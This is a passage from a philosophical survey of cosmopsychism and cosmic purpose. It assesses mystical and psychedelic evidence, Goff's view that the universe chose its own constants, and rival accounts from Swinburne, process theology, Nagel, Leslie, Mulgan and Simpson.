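The cosmic minds in these accounts have little in common. Kastrup's is instinctive and not self-aware, so it might have drives but could hardly have planned for intelligent life. Sprigge's is perfect and content, so it seems to have no reason to bring anything about. Albahari's universal consciousness has no contents of its own and belongs to nobody, so there is no one to want anything. Vivekananda's God does act, but in play. We can't tell which account is right by counting assumptions, because all four assume only consciousness.

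Marshall suggests that we consult mystics to learn what it is like to be the universe. Only a bat knows what it is like to be a bat, and the same should hold for the universe. But if our consciousness depends on the universe's, a person might sometimes become aware of the universe's consciousness from within. What it is like to be the universe would then be an empirical question, with mystics' reports as evidence.

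He offers three reports. A young man prone to trances wrote in 1890 that he had floated in an ocean of light and joy and had been everybody at once. At seven, David Spangler felt a great presence embrace him, then saw the universe as a golden wheel of stars and galaxies, and for an instant seemed to see it as the presence did. Jean Houston was six and sitting on a windowsill in Brooklyn when, as she remembered it, she became everything, including the fig tree, the puppies in the closet and the planets.

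Such experiences often bring a feeling of love, joy and complete knowledge. Marshall concludes that if they are a guide to the universe's mind, that mind is highly advanced. This favours views like Sprigge's over Kastrup's, although Marshall is not sure whether that mind is content. Plotinus, the ancient Platonist, drew on similar experiences but thought that true contentment came only from union with something beyond the cosmic mind. Marshall also allows that love and compassion may have entered the universe's experience late, as creatures like us developed them.

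He warns that three accounts are not a representative sample and that researchers can pick accounts that suit them. He adds that mystics may find their experiences hard to take in and report. Some experiences draw on astronomical images the person already knew, and he does not take these at face value. Spangler's wheel of galaxies looks like one of them. The sources of the three reports are also a worry. The first appeared in a 1913 book by a flamboyant hypnotist and mind-reader, who apparently had such trances himself. Spangler and Houston published their childhood memories more than thirty years after the events.

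Mystics' reports also disagree with one another. Advaitins report an awareness with no objects in it, while Houston described a universe full of music and companionship. Marshall himself, drawing on Leibniz, suggests that there may be many cosmic subjects, each containing the whole universe and all the others. A defender could say, perhaps rightly, that different mystics reach different levels of reality, but if every report is true of some level, no report can count against a theory.

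R. C. Zaehner, a scholar of mysticism, thought it irrational to suppose that a human being could be identical with the universe. Marshall answers that the "I" in Houston's report was a wider consciousness that she was at a deeper level, not the six-year-old girl. This removes the contradiction, but it assumes that such a consciousness exists, which is what the reports were supposed to show.

### Psychedelics and changed beliefs

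Psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin can cause experiences very similar to mystical ones, which lets researchers study more of these experiences. Marshall notes that the senses sometimes seem to merge in mystical experience, especially when a psychedelic has caused it, and that this happens most with light and sound. He suggests that the universe's own experience may be like this, with colour, sound and taste fused into a single quality. But a drug could have the same effect by disturbing how the brain handles the senses, even if the universe had no experience of its own.

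Psychedelics might also change what people believe about mind and matter, but this is hard to measure. A survey of people who say a psychedelic changed their beliefs can't show how often this happens, and the respondents may misremember what they used to think. Researchers can avoid both problems by questioning people before and after they take the drug. But people who plan to take a psychedelic may hope it will change how they see the world, and without a comparison group, researchers can't separate the effect of that hope from the effect of the drug.

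Even if psychedelics make people more willing to see mind in nature, that would not quite support cosmopsychism, because thinking that a fern is conscious is different from thinking that one mind includes the fern and everything else. A change of belief also doesn't show that the new belief is true. If a drug made people believe in ghosts, we would want to know how it did so before treating their belief as evidence that ghosts exist.

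### Whether a brain cause makes an experience false

Many sceptics think brain chemistry and culture can explain all of these reports. A healthy brain keeps track of where the body ends and the rest of the world begins. If a drug or a trance disturbs that process, people will feel that they have merged with everything. Their culture then supplies the details, so a devotee of Kali sees the goddess and an American child sees galaxies. If people would have the same experiences in a universe without a mind, the experiences are no reason to believe that the universe has one.

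Defenders of mystical experience reply that every experience has a cause in the brain, including accurate ones. A neuroscientist could trace everything that happens in your brain when you look at a tree, and the tree would still be real. An idealist can add that the brain is only how an inner life looks from outside, so we should expect the brain to change when someone's experience widens. Kastrup thinks the boundary around a mind becomes porous when the body's metabolism slows.

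The reply is right that a brain cause does not make an experience false, but it gives us no reason to think the experience true. The tree is part of the explanation of your seeing it, because light from it reached your eyes, and you can check by touching it or asking a friend. To know whether mystical reports are evidence for a cosmic mind, we have to ask how much more likely they would be if there were one:

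P(reports | cosmic mind) / P(reports | no cosmic mind)

If this ratio is close to 1, the reports are very weak evidence either way. Physicalists can readily expect people to have such experiences, given what drugs and trances do to the brain, so the bottom number is not small. The top number depends on the kind of cosmic mind. An instinctive one like Kastrup's gives us little reason to expect reports of boundless love. The ratio may be somewhat above 1, but it is probably too small to persuade anyone who already found a cosmic mind very improbable.

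Albahari begins from Aldous Huxley's observation that the same theme recurs among Christians, Taoists, Hindus and Buddhists. Strømme makes a similar appeal, and Lövgren replies that a belief does not become reasonable by being widespread. This dismisses the appeal a little too quickly, because independent witnesses who agree usually deserve some trust. But people everywhere also have much the same brain, so they may agree because they share an illusion, as they do when the moon looks bigger near the horizon.

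Knowledge that a mystic could not have gained any other way would be much better evidence. Houston felt as if she knew everything and as if the farthest star were next door, but she reported no fact about the star that an astronomer could check. Perhaps what mystics learn can't be put into words. If so, it may still convince them, but they can't share their reasons with anyone else.

Philip Goff has had a mystical experience. In *My Worst Performance Ever*, Goff (2026) writes that he takes such experiences to be real insights into the nature of reality, and that he might be a Buddhist or a follower of Advaita Vedanta if he had nothing else to go on. He is neither because he thinks there is separate evidence that the universe has a purpose, including the fine-tuning of physics for life, and that such a purpose does not fit well with either tradition.

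## The universe as an agent that chose its own laws

Goff did not always believe that the universe has a purpose. In a 2017 book he defended cosmopsychism only as a theory of consciousness. He reasoned that human intelligence is the product of millions of years of natural selection, and that because the universe has no such history, its consciousness is plausibly "simply a mess", a phrase Marshall quotes. By February 2018, in an essay for the online magazine *Aeon*, he was suggesting that the universe had picked its own laws because it recognised what was valuable. *Philip Goff returns with panpsychism* (2018), a hostile post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes the proposal that the universe's mind connects facts about value with facts about the cosmos.

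He developed this view, which he called agentive cosmopsychism, in *Did the universe design itself?*, published online in late 2018 and in print in 2019. He revised it in his book *Why?* (2023) and renamed it teleological cosmopsychism.

### Why a mindless universe would not be enough

For life to be possible, several numbers in physics apparently had to fall within very narrow ranges. The strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, has a strength of 0.007 on the scale Goff uses. At 0.006 or below, the universe would have contained only hydrogen, and at 0.008 or above, the hydrogen would have fused into heavier elements. Complex chemistry would have been impossible in both cases. Goff makes the common but controversial assumption that it was not by luck that the numbers came out right for life.

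A cosmopsychist could try to explain the numbers without giving the universe any intelligence, by supposing that it was simply disposed to develop laws with those numbers. Goff replies that it would then be an "intolerable fluke" that the universe had this disposition and not one of the countless others. Suppose you bet on six, and a die lands on six twenty times in a row. A weighted die would explain the run, but if nobody weighted it on purpose, it would still be remarkable that it favours the number you bet on.

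Goff therefore looks for a disposition whose connection with life is not accidental, and he proposes the disposition to act for reasons. People choose a restaurant because they see that the meal would be enjoyable. If the universe could see that a world with life is better than a world of hydrogen, it would have a reason to choose numbers that allow life. So he treats the universe as a conscious agent, meaning something that can recognise and respond to reasons, or facts about value.

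This argument works well against a disposition to produce one exact list of numbers, but less well against a general mindless tendency towards life, because such a tendency is much less specific than the numbers it would explain. In a later interview with Nigel Warburton, *The best books on Cosmic Purpose*, Goff took seriously the possibility that nature has goals with no conscious mind behind them.

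### Laws as limits on what the universe can do

A human being's capacity to act for reasons presumably depends on the brain. Goff proposes that the universe's capacity depends on nothing more fundamental, which is how people usually think of God or the angels. He also proposes that everything that happens, even a stone falling, is something the universe does for a reason.

Goff argues that nothing we observe counts against this. He relies on David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who argued that we see one event regularly follow another but never see what makes it follow. Physicists can work out exactly how a stone will fall, but watching more stones won't settle whether powers in its particles or a decision of the universe makes it fall.

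But if the universe does whatever it has most reason to do, it is hard to see why it sometimes lets stones fall on people, or what role is left for the laws of physics. Knight-Jadczyk (2024), in *Why? The Purpose of the Universe – Part Seven*, quotes a passage from the book in which Goff asks whether there shouldn't be just one law, "Do Your Best". Goff answers both objections by taking the laws of physics to describe the limits of the universe's power. At each moment the universe does the best it can within what the laws allow, given its current state. Because energy is conserved, for example, it can't create or destroy matter and can only alter itself.

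Nothing outside the universe imposes these limits. Goff treats them as a basic fact, much as he thinks other philosophers treat basic powers, such as an electron's power to repel other electrons. Those philosophers pick whichever powers fit the observations and don't explain why electrons have them, and he picks the limits on his universe in the same way. This is a fair defence, but it means the behaviour of stones and stars can't support his view, because he has fitted the view to that behaviour. In the 2023 book he describes a universe that responds to value as "empirically indiscernible" from an impersonal one. Any evidence for his view has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from the numbers in the laws.

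The limits may also be very tight. If the laws are deterministic, the state of the universe at one time fixes every later state, so the universe has only one option at each moment. It could still be acting for a reason, but its grasp of value would make no difference to what happened. If the laws leave some events to chance, the universe might be able to steer them, but then fortunate outcomes should be more common than physicists calculate, and physicists have found no such bias. So if the universe ever made an important choice, it most likely did so before the laws took their present form.

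### A choice in the first instant

The universe could not have chosen its laws before it existed, as a God who preceded it could have. So Goff places the choice in the Planck epoch, the first 10⁻⁴³ seconds of cosmic history. Current physical theories cover this period very poorly, and they do not require the constants to have had their values from the start.

Goff supposes that laws of some kind held even then. They determined the form of the later laws but not the numbers in them. For instance, they might have determined that gravity weakens with the square of distance, but not how strong it is. The universe then chose numbers that allow intelligent life, because intelligent life is of great value. From then on it had to follow the completed laws.

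Goff expects to be accused of "mystery-mongering", since he puts the crucial event where nobody can check it. He replies that the universe did come out of the Planck epoch with numbers suited to life, and that we should accept the best explanation of this. That is reasonable, although physicists' ignorance of the period only leaves his account possible and doesn't support it. A more serious difficulty is that the universe did not choose the form of its laws or the range of numbers open to it. If none of the available combinations had allowed chemistry, the universe could have recognised the value of life and still produced none. Goff can explain why the universe chose an option that allowed life, but he has to accept as a basic fact that such an option existed.

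### Foreseeing the results

Life appeared billions of years after the Planck epoch, so to choose numbers for the sake of life, the universe must have known what each choice would lead to. Goff proposes that it has a basic disposition to form mental representations of the complete future consequences of every choice open to it. These representations form spontaneously, much as a memory can come to mind without effort, and don't depend on calculation or experience.

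The disposition Goff adds is simple in the sense that one sentence can describe it, but the representations would be enormously complicated. Each would have to include every star and every living thing in one possible history of the universe, and there would be at least one for every available choice. Goff admits that they make his theory considerably less simple, although he thinks that a vast collection of other universes would make it less simple still.

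He also sketches a way in which the disposition might follow from something more basic. Suppose the universe is directly aware of its own power to act, much as we are directly aware of our experiences. Then:

1. To grasp a power is to grasp what it could produce, so at the first moment the universe grasps every state it could bring about at the second.
2. In each of those states the universe would have a certain power to act, so it grasps those later powers too.
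3. Through them it grasps every state it could bring about at the third moment, and so on through the whole future.

This reasoning suits the universe better than it would suit a person. You can know that you are able to throw a ball and still be wrong about where it will land, because the wind may catch it, whereas nothing outside the universe can interfere with what it does. But the first step is doubtful. People can be vividly aware of their anger without knowing what it will make them do, so direct awareness of a state doesn't generally reveal everything the state could lead to. Mapping Ignorance's *Raiders of the lost purpose (3)* (2024) raises the related question of why the universe would not need something like a brain to compare the results of different laws. Goff falls back on the point that theists also take God's knowledge to be basic, which is true but will reassure only people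 who have no difficulty with God's knowledge.

### The trouble with low entropy

This account does not easily fit the fact that the universe began with very little entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder. Without that initial order, there would have been no stars or living things. Goff calls the low starting entropy the "hardest bit of fine-tuning" for him to explain.

The universe could set the strength of gravity by choosing a single number, but its entropy depends on how its matter is arranged. So it seems that the universe could have chosen a low entropy only by choosing exactly where all its matter would go. If it could do that, it could presumably have arranged matter to avoid a great deal of later misery, and Goff could no longer blame that misery on the universe's limited power.

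He needs a universe that could choose its level of entropy but not the exact arrangement of its matter. His suggestion uses superposition, in which a quantum system is in a combination of several states at once. Perhaps the universe put itself into a superposition of many arrangements of matter, all with the same low entropy, and the superposition then collapsed into one of them at random.

Goff offers this only as a possibility, and it is consistent, but he has clearly designed this mixture of power and powerlessness to avoid the problem. The mixture also makes his overall position harder to make coherent. His agent is the universe as the one basic thing, and Schaffer's quantum argument that the universe is basic is strongest if its quantum state never collapses.

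### Acting on value and not on desire

Even if the universe chose its constants, we may have no idea what it would be likely to choose. The philosopher of science Elliott Sober raises this objection against arguments for design in general. He argues that we recognise signs of design because we know what human designers tend to do, and that this knowledge helps us less the less a supposed designer resembles a human being.

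Goff thinks the objection might succeed against a universe with the kind of motives that Hume attributed to people. In Hume's account, we don't adopt our most basic desires for any reason. A cosmic mind of that kind might want anything, including tungsten or random chaos. If we learned that such a mind had chosen the constants, we would be no more inclined to expect constants that allow life.

Goff's universe brings something about because it sees that it is worth bringing about, not because it happens to have a desire for it. He draws on the philosopher Richard Swinburne's argument that an agent who knows what is best, and has no conflicting desires, will inevitably do it. People sometimes know they should get up but stay in bed because they want to stay warm. Goff suspects that Swinburne exaggerates, but he wouldn't be surprised if an agent without conflicting desires did what it had reason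 to do. If intelligent life is objectively valuable, meaning that its value doesn't depend on what anyone prefers, we can expect the universe to choose laws that allow it. Goff is committed to this view of motivation only for the universe and leaves open whether humans work the same way.

The universe might have a faulty grasp of value or irrational desires. Goff answers with another idea from Swinburne, that scientists assume a quantity is zero or infinite until they have evidence otherwise. They assumed that light travelled infinitely fast, for instance, until observations showed that it didn't. Likewise, a flawless grasp of value is simpler than one with some particular flaw, and having no irrational desires is simpler than having a few. Swinburne argues in the same way that a God with unlimited power is simpler than a God with limited power. Goff agrees that such a God is simpler, but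 he thinks the suffering in the world outweighs that simplicity.

One could also explain the suffering by supposing that the universe has unlimited power and poor judgement. Goff prefers to limit its power because the laws of physics already specify the limits, whereas we would have to invent the faults in its judgement. He is probably right, but his prediction is still weak. To predict what a universe with perfect judgement would choose, we need to know what its options are and which of them is best. Someone who thought that conscious life brings more misery than joy would expect such a universe to choose laws under which only hydrogen forms and life never appears.

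### Gaudry's universe with an urge

Before Goff, Justin Gaudry had proposed that a conscious universe set its own constants. Less than three months after coining the word "cosmopsychism", Gaudry published *The Goldilocks Enigma* (2008), a post on Panexperientialism about the physicist Paul Davies's book of the same name. Gaudry contacted Goff after Goff had published a popular version of the idea, and Goff credits him in the last note of the paper.

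Gaudry wanted to keep the cosmic mind as simple as possible, so he looked for its motive in the universe's observable history. The universe began as a nearly featureless gas and later differentiated into galaxies, stars and planets. He inferred that the cosmic mind has an urge to differentiate itself. An urge alone would not be enough, because the constants took their values near the start, long before most of the differentiation. He therefore added a simple kind of foresight. A dog that leaps for a ball knows how high to jump without knowing any physics, and the universe might anticipate its own development by a similar instinct.

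He also considered a variant of a suggestion by Davies, in which a later and more intelligent universe reaches back in time and adjusts its own beginning. He preferred the instinct, though he admitted that this preference was probably just intuition. He said the instinct's main weakness is that nobody has observed anything in the early universe that could play the part of the neurons that fire in a dog's brain when it anticipates a catch. This problem is worse for Goff's universe, because it foresees the whole future in every detail.

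By Goff's standards, the urge Gaudry attributes to the universe is a given desire, and it would be luck that the universe had that desire and not another. But Gaudry's account has the advantage that he infers the urge from the history of the universe and doesn't need objective value, while Goff's explanation fails if nothing is objectively valuable.

### The wave function as the agent

After trying out his idea in *Aeon*, Goff decided for a while that a multiverse explained fine-tuning better. *Purposeful universe* describes how he came to believe in cosmic purpose. He had been an atheist since he was fourteen. When he joined Durham University he had to teach the philosophy of religion, and he became convinced by both the argument from suffering against God and the argument from fine-tuning for God. A few weeks later he realised that the two arguments don't conflict, because suffering counts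 against an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God, while fine-tuning supports only some kind of purpose. Long discussions with probability theorists also persuaded him that the reasoning behind the multiverse was mistaken.

In *Why?* he therefore compares several kinds of purpose that don't require such a God. For example, a designer with limited powers might have made the universe, or the laws of nature might have goals built into them. In a passage that Knight-Jadczyk quotes, he judges that laws with goals assume the least and that a designer explains more. He favors a conscious universe because it offers the deeper explanation without requiring anything besides the universe. He holds this view tentatively, and told the Templeton Foundation that any definite statement about cosmic purpose is "incredibly speculative and uncertain".

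In the book, Goff also proposes more exactly that the conscious agent is the universe's wave function, as described by Bohmian mechanics. In this interpretation of quantum mechanics, named after the physicist David Bohm, every particle always has a definite position, and a single wave function for the whole universe guides all the particles at once. In the words Mapping Ignorance quotes, the wave function is "aware of the complete future consequences of the options available to it", and it chooses the best. On this proposal, the best option during the Planck epoch was to put itself into a state that would make the universe fit for life. It has behaved in an apparently mechanical way ever since because it has had so few options.

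In the 2019 paper, the agent was the universe as a whole, and everything else existed because of it. In the Bohmian version, the agent is the wave function, which is only one part of physical reality, though it affects all the rest. There are also particles, which Goff thinks respond to reasons in a rudimentary way. Arguments for treating the whole universe as basic therefore don't directly support the Bohmian version. The Bohmian wave function also never collapses, which rules out the earlier account of entropy. Perhaps the wave function could instead determine the entropy without controlling exactly where the particles start.

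Goff also describes a conscious universe that has no grasp of value. It might be a field extending through all of space that understands nothing and just does what it feels like doing. He says it would behave predictably but would not be trying to maximise the good. A cosmopsychist who finds Goff's agent implausible can accept this version instead and lose only the explanation of fine-tuning.

### From cosmic purpose to a God of limited power

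Even the 2019 paper left room for something closer to a traditional God. Some philosophers argue that the Big Bang must have had a timeless cause. Goff suggested that if they are right, the cause could be the universe itself in a non-physical phase. Being physical would then be a phase of the universe, as adulthood is a phase of a person's life, and the universe could also exist outside space and time.

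His later writings are more openly religious. *Philip Goff*, a review of *Why?* in the *ISCAST Journal*, reports that the book ends with his journey to a "heretical" faith that draws on mysticism and the hypothesis of a limited designer. *Philip Goff's Pan Optimism* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, calls this faith heretical Christianity and notes that it relies more on community than on doctrine.

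In *A God of Limited Power* (*Philosophy Now*, end of 2024), Goff defends the idea of a good God who may be able to build only from simple beginnings. Such a God could have created intelligent life only through evolution, with all the suffering it involves. Goff thinks that limited power also makes better sense of the Christian belief that God became human. Becoming human might have been the only way for a timeless and immaterial God to let creatures who live in time share in a timeless existence. This God would presumably want us to survive death but might not be able to arrange it, so Goff considers an afterlife a reasonable hope.

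By September 2026 Goff was a practising Anglican who accepted much of the theology of the Eastern Orthodox church. As he understands that theology, the story of Jesus is about God and the universe becoming one. He still believed that God's power is limited, and he thought the disciples who met the risen Jesus had seen visions rather than touched a body.

If God and the universe have yet to become one, the mind with the purpose is no longer simply the universe's own. Parrish (2022) had already argued in *Philip Goff's Cosmopsychism* that Goff's theory was a version of theism. That is hard to accept for the agent of the 2019 paper, which is the physical universe and has no maker, but it fits the God of the later writings. In 2019 Goff objected that theism requires an immaterial being as well as a physical universe, and that objection now applies to his own view.

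## Purpose without a conscious universe: God, directed laws and value itself

The universe could have a purpose without having a mind of its own. Most people who have believed in a cosmic purpose have attributed it to God. Others attribute it to laws of nature that favour life, or think the universe exists simply because it is good. In his interview with the Templeton Foundation, Goff also allowed for an amoral creator, or a software engineer in another universe who is running ours as a simulation.

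### An unlimited mind as the simplest start

Goff borrowed ideas about simplicity for his conscious universe from Richard Swinburne, who uses them to argue for God. In *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe* (2010), Swinburne asks what could have caused a vast number of particles that all obey the same few laws and sometimes make up conscious beings. Countless hypotheses would lead us to expect this, including many gods, one weak god, or a first speck of matter with just the right powers. He thinks we should choose the simplest. Physicists do the same when they say that gravity weakens with the square of distance rather than a power very slightly greater than two, although they could not tell the two laws apart by measurement.

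A person must last for some time and have some power, some true beliefs and some choice about what to do. Swinburne argues that the simplest kind of person has all of these without limit, because "all" is an easier idea to grasp than any particular large number. He then tries to derive most of God's traditional attributes from two of them, unlimited power and perfect freedom:

1. A person with unlimited power can knowingly bring about anything that is logically possible.
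2. That person must know the whole past and every necessary truth, because some options can be described only in terms of them. Nobody could knowingly start a third world war without knowing that there had already been two.
3. The necessary truths include the basic truths of morality, so this person knows what is good.
4. A perfectly free person has no irrational desires, and so will do the best thing, or at least something good if there is no best thing.

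On this definition, perfect freedom is only the absence of irrational desires. Swinburne thinks an absence is always simpler than a presence, so God needs just one positive property, everlasting unlimited power.

A mind that knows the entire past sounds very complicated, as does the foresight of Goff's universe. Swinburne replies that God's beliefs are a single state, like what you see through a window before you put any of it into words. But a view of a forest contains more than a view of one tree, even if you take in each at a glance.

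Philosophers also dispute the principle that unlimited quantities are simpler than large limited ones. Swinburne supports it by appealing to mathematics and to scientists' preferences, but Gwiazda (2009), in *Richard Swinburne, The Existence of God, and Principle P*, argues that both appeals fail. Miller (2016), in *Is theism a simple hypothesis?*, defends Swinburne's side. Even if the principle is right about which ideas are easy to grasp, claiming that reality is likely to match them is a further step, and "no power at all" is as easy to grasp as "unlimited power".

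Swinburne is more convincing when he compares God with a mindless first object that has the power to produce a good universe. Such an object would also need a tendency to always use that power, and a second power to stop other things from producing anything bad. A mind needs fewer extras, because seeing that something is good already gives it a motive to act. But cosmopsychists can say the same of a universe that recognises value. Swinburne's best point against them is that they have to accept a universe with one particular set of limits, while his God has only those of logic. Such a God, though, could have prevented the world's suffering.

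### From conscious matter to a creator

Leidenhag (2024) argues in *Minding Creation*, a reply to critics of her 2021 book of the same name, that panpsychists have their own reason to consider a creator. They refuse to believe that experience simply appears in unfeeling matter, so she finds it odd for them to believe that a universe containing experience simply exists. If they kept asking for explanations, she thinks, they would arrive at a first cause.

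Goff (2023), in *Should panpsychists be Christians?*, replies that these are separate demands. A panpsychist can insist that whatever arises from more basic things must be intelligible in terms of them, without demanding that the most basic things be intelligible too. Leidenhag, borrowing a phrase from one of Goff's own books, says that this limit "feels like a fiddle". But a person can try to explain how brains produce experience without also having to explain why there is a universe.

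Goff wants to go further, because he finds it nearly as hard to believe that the universe exists for no reason as to believe that two and two make five. He argues that there must be an explanation of why there is something rather than nothing, and that only a thing that explains its own existence could provide it. An endless series of universes, each producing the next, would not be enough, because we could still ask why that series exists rather than an endless series of ghosts. Anyone who fully understood the nature of a self-explaining thing would see that it had to exist, just as anyone who understands what a square circle is can see that there are none.

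As Goff admits, nobody has such a grasp of anything, so we can't tell by reflection alone whether the self-explaining thing is intelligent, or whether there is only one. It might be God, the universe or the quantum vacuum. Goff prefers the universe, since we already know it exists.

Leidenhag answers that the order of the universe and its suitability for life point to a single intelligent source. She also doubts that the universe had to exist, because so much about it looks as if it could have been otherwise. Goff suggests that the universe had a timeless phase which caused the Big Bang, and she replies that a timeless conscious cause of the physical world sounds very much like God. She thinks he is now arguing about which kind of God there is.

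Her point about things that could have been otherwise is a problem for Goff. In 2019 he treated the limits on the universe's power as a basic fact. If the universe's nature explains why it exists, then either that nature also explains those limits, though nobody can see how, or some facts have no explanation.

Leidenhag has also had to weaken her claim. Buckareff (2023), in *Should panpsychists be supernaturalists?*, points out that panpsychists object to experience arising from something utterly unlike it. By the same reasoning, a purely mental creator with no location could not have produced an extended universe, which is utterly unlike it. Leidenhag accepts that this reasoning, strictly applied, leads to a universe grounded in God rather than the creation from nothing she believes in. She now says only that panpsychism fits well with theism and that panpsychists should be open to it. That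 claim is reasonable, but a panpsychist can accept it and remain an atheist.

### A God who can only persuade

Process theologians, who follow the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, deny that God is all-powerful. David Ray Griffin, one of the best known, holds that God acts only by placing higher ideals in creatures' minds to lure them towards something better. On his view, God could not have stopped the Holocaust, because the Nazis ignored the lure.

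This power would be very limited if only humans had minds. But process theologians believe that the basic events of nature also have experience, and that each makes some small choice. God can therefore try to persuade matter as well as people. On this view, the history of the cosmos is God's long and only partly successful attempt to draw out richer forms of life. Of all the religious views discussed here, this one makes the most use of panpsychism.

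Leidenhag objected in her book that process theologians can't explain why suffering is so unequally distributed or guarantee that good will win. Goff thinks they can easily explain the inequality by the misuse of free will and by natural processes that God barely controls, and that they can hope for a happy ending without a guarantee. Miracles trouble him more. If God can only persuade, it is hard to see how God could have raised Jesus from the dead, and if God can do such things, we may wonder why they don't happen more often.

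A God who only persuades also needs something to persuade. Process theologians generally reject creation from nothing and suppose that some kind of world has always existed alongside God. They avoid blaming God for everything in that world, but they leave both God and the world to be accounted for, while Swinburne leaves only God.

### Laws that lean towards life

Thomas Nagel, an atheist, argues in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) that physics and evolutionary theory cannot fully explain consciousness, reason and value. He wants an account that makes all three an "unsurprising if not inevitable consequence" of the natural order, and he suggests that some laws of nature are directed towards them. Lott (2014), in *Explaining Value*, reads him as making value the goal that explains why living things arose and evolved.

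An ordinary law specifies what will follow from the present state of things, or how probable each outcome is, regardless of what those outcomes lead to later. Nagel's laws would depend on those later results. Nagel sets two conditions for such laws in a passage that Yates (2013) quotes in a critical notice of *Mind and Cosmos*. The ordinary laws must leave some events to chance, and the outcomes on the way to life must be more probable than those laws alone would make them.

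Suppose that a molecule can react in ten ways, each with a 10 per cent chance according to physics, and that only one reaction is a step towards molecules that copy themselves. A directed law might raise the chance of that reaction to 30 per cent. Nothing about the molecule's present state would explain the increase. Chemists could in principle detect it, which would show that the probabilities given by physics were wrong. Goff makes this point against the theologian Robert Russell, who thinks that God can act through quantum chance without breaking any laws. Quantum theory gives exact probabilities, so shifting them breaks the laws just as much as stopping a planet in its orbit would.

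Nagel's best argument for such laws is that they remove a coincidence. Suppose evolution explains why we have our brains, and a separate law makes brains like ours conscious. Evolution had nothing to do with that law, so it would be a coincidence that evolution produced anything the law applies to. If nature was directed towards consciousness from the start, there is no coincidence.

Yates objects that Nagel confuses this complaint with a different one, that consciousness was improbable. An event can have a good explanation and still have been improbable. For example, smoking can explain a heavy smoker's death from lung cancer, even though most heavy smokers do not die of it. Yates also asks why consciousness needs a purpose when a pleasant afternoon, which may depend just as much on chance, does not. Nagel can answer that consciousness is objectively more valuable, but then his argument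 will persuade only people who accept objective value and think valuable things are less likely to be coincidences.

The philosopher of science John Dupré is harsher in his review of *Mind and Cosmos* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He says the only evidence for directed laws is that they would make creatures like us more likely. When he was born, he points out, it was very unlikely that he would one day review a book by a famous philosopher, but it became less unlikely as his life went on, and how it happened is no mystery. In the same way, reason was very improbable on a young, hot planet and much less so once there were social animals with complex nervous systems.

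A directed law explains nothing if it amounts to the claim that life appeared because nature tends to produce life. It would explain something if it specified which reactions become more probable, and by how much, because it would then predict things we don't already know. Nagel offers no such law, and according to Scientific American's *Is Scientific Materialism "Almost Certainly False"?* he admits that he has no idea what form the new theory would take. His laws also work by changing the odds of chance events within a universe whose constants are already settled. To explain why the constants suit life, he would need another kind of directed law that operated before the constants had their values.

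### Value as the reason for existence

In *Value and Existence* (1979), the Canadian philosopher John Leslie defends axiarchism, the view that the universe exists because it is good that it should. He thinks there is an ethical need for a good universe, and that this need is enough to produce one without a mind or a directed law.

Leslie's proposal deserves a hearing because it could explain why there is something rather than nothing without assuming that something already exists. Explanations that appeal to God or a first particle do assume this. Leslie starts from a fact that could hold even if nothing existed. If there had been no people, matter or God, it would arguably still have been true that a world of happy creatures would be better than there being nothing.

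The obvious objection is that value does not do anything by itself. It would be good for a starving village to have food, but somebody has to notice the need and send food. In every case we know of, value makes a difference only through a mind that recognises it. Leslie claims only that the ethical need for a good universe may produce one. He does not claim that every ethical need brings about what is needed, and one need can conflict with another. He is right that logic does not rule out his claim, but logic does not show that it is true either.

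Swinburne recasts Leslie's idea as a physical object with a power to produce good things, and then argues that God would be simpler. This is not quite fair, since Leslie's point was to start without any object, but Swinburne does it because he believes all laws are powers that things have. Another of his objections doesn't depend on this belief. He thinks that a world with as much suffering as ours is good overall only if its creator suffers along with the creatures, and that only a person can suffer. But Leslie could reply that if it would be so good for a suffering creator to exist, the creator too exists because of that goodness.

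Leslie's view need not conflict with belief in a cosmic mind. In *Infinite Minds* (2001), he argues that value produces an infinite number of divine minds, and that our universe exists as part of what one of them thinks. Buckareff counts him among the pantheists who also accept panpsychism. A cosmopsychist could adapt his claim about value and say that a conscious universe exists because it is good that it should.

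### A purpose that has nothing to do with us

Tim Mulgan argues in *Purpose in the Universe* (2015) that the universe has a purpose but that human beings are irrelevant to it, a view he calls ananthropocentric purposivism. He accepts much of the theist case for a cosmic purpose and much of the atheist case against a God who cares about us, including the arguments from suffering and from the tiny part of the universe we occupy. He thinks these cases are compatible, though believers and atheists usually treat them as opposed, because a cosmic purpose implies nothing about human welfare.

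This is an attractive way to keep purpose and avoid the problem of evil, but it makes the purpose harder to detect. Suppose the universe exists for the sake of elegant mathematical laws. Many elegant laws would presumably allow no life, so it would still be luck that ours do. If the purpose is instead to produce minds much greater than ours, we would expect laws that permit life, and humans might be a by-product. Mulgan can therefore use the fact that physical laws permit life as evidence only if the purpose requires life or something very like it, even if it doesn't require humans.

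### Mind as the form of the cosmos

The philosopher William Simpson does attribute a mind to the cosmos, but he starts from Aristotle's account of living things rather than from consciousness. On Aristotle's view, called hylomorphism, a living thing is matter organised by a form, which makes it a single organism with aims of its own. *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics* (Simpson 2024) extends this account to the cosmos.

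Simpson starts by asking what a law of nature is. If laws are rules imposed on things that could equally well have obeyed other rules, then laws so well suited to life suggest a lawgiver outside nature. If laws are only the best summary of what happens, they seem to depend on human standards for a good summary. He prefers to say that laws describe the powers of things, as the law of electric repulsion describes what charged particles can do. A power is always a power to do something in particular, so he thinks nature has some directedness built into it.

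Like Goff in his later work, Simpson uses Bohmian mechanics, but he takes the wave function to represent a power of the whole cosmos to steer its particles, not to be a conscious agent. The arrangement of the particles changes, and there could have been more or fewer particles, so he asks what keeps this power the same. His answer is a cosmic substance with an unchanging form, from which the particles get their identity. If the form directs all the particles towards life and complexity, the cosmos is more like an organism than a machine. Simpson compares the form to the ancient world soul. He adds that none of this changes the equations of physics.

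Simpson claims an advantage over ordinary cosmopsychists, who start with a conscious universe and then have to add that it has aims. A form supplies both, because experience and aims belong to one activity in a hylomorphic whole. He is right that consciousness alone doesn't explain purpose, but he moves too quickly from powers to purposes. Salt has the power to dissolve in water without intending to. George Molnar, one of the philosophers who revived the idea of powers, thought that all powers are directed at something and still denied that particles have minds. Simpson also has no settled account of how human minds fit inside the cosmic one, though he suspects that people and animals have forms of their own.

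### Where the explanations stop

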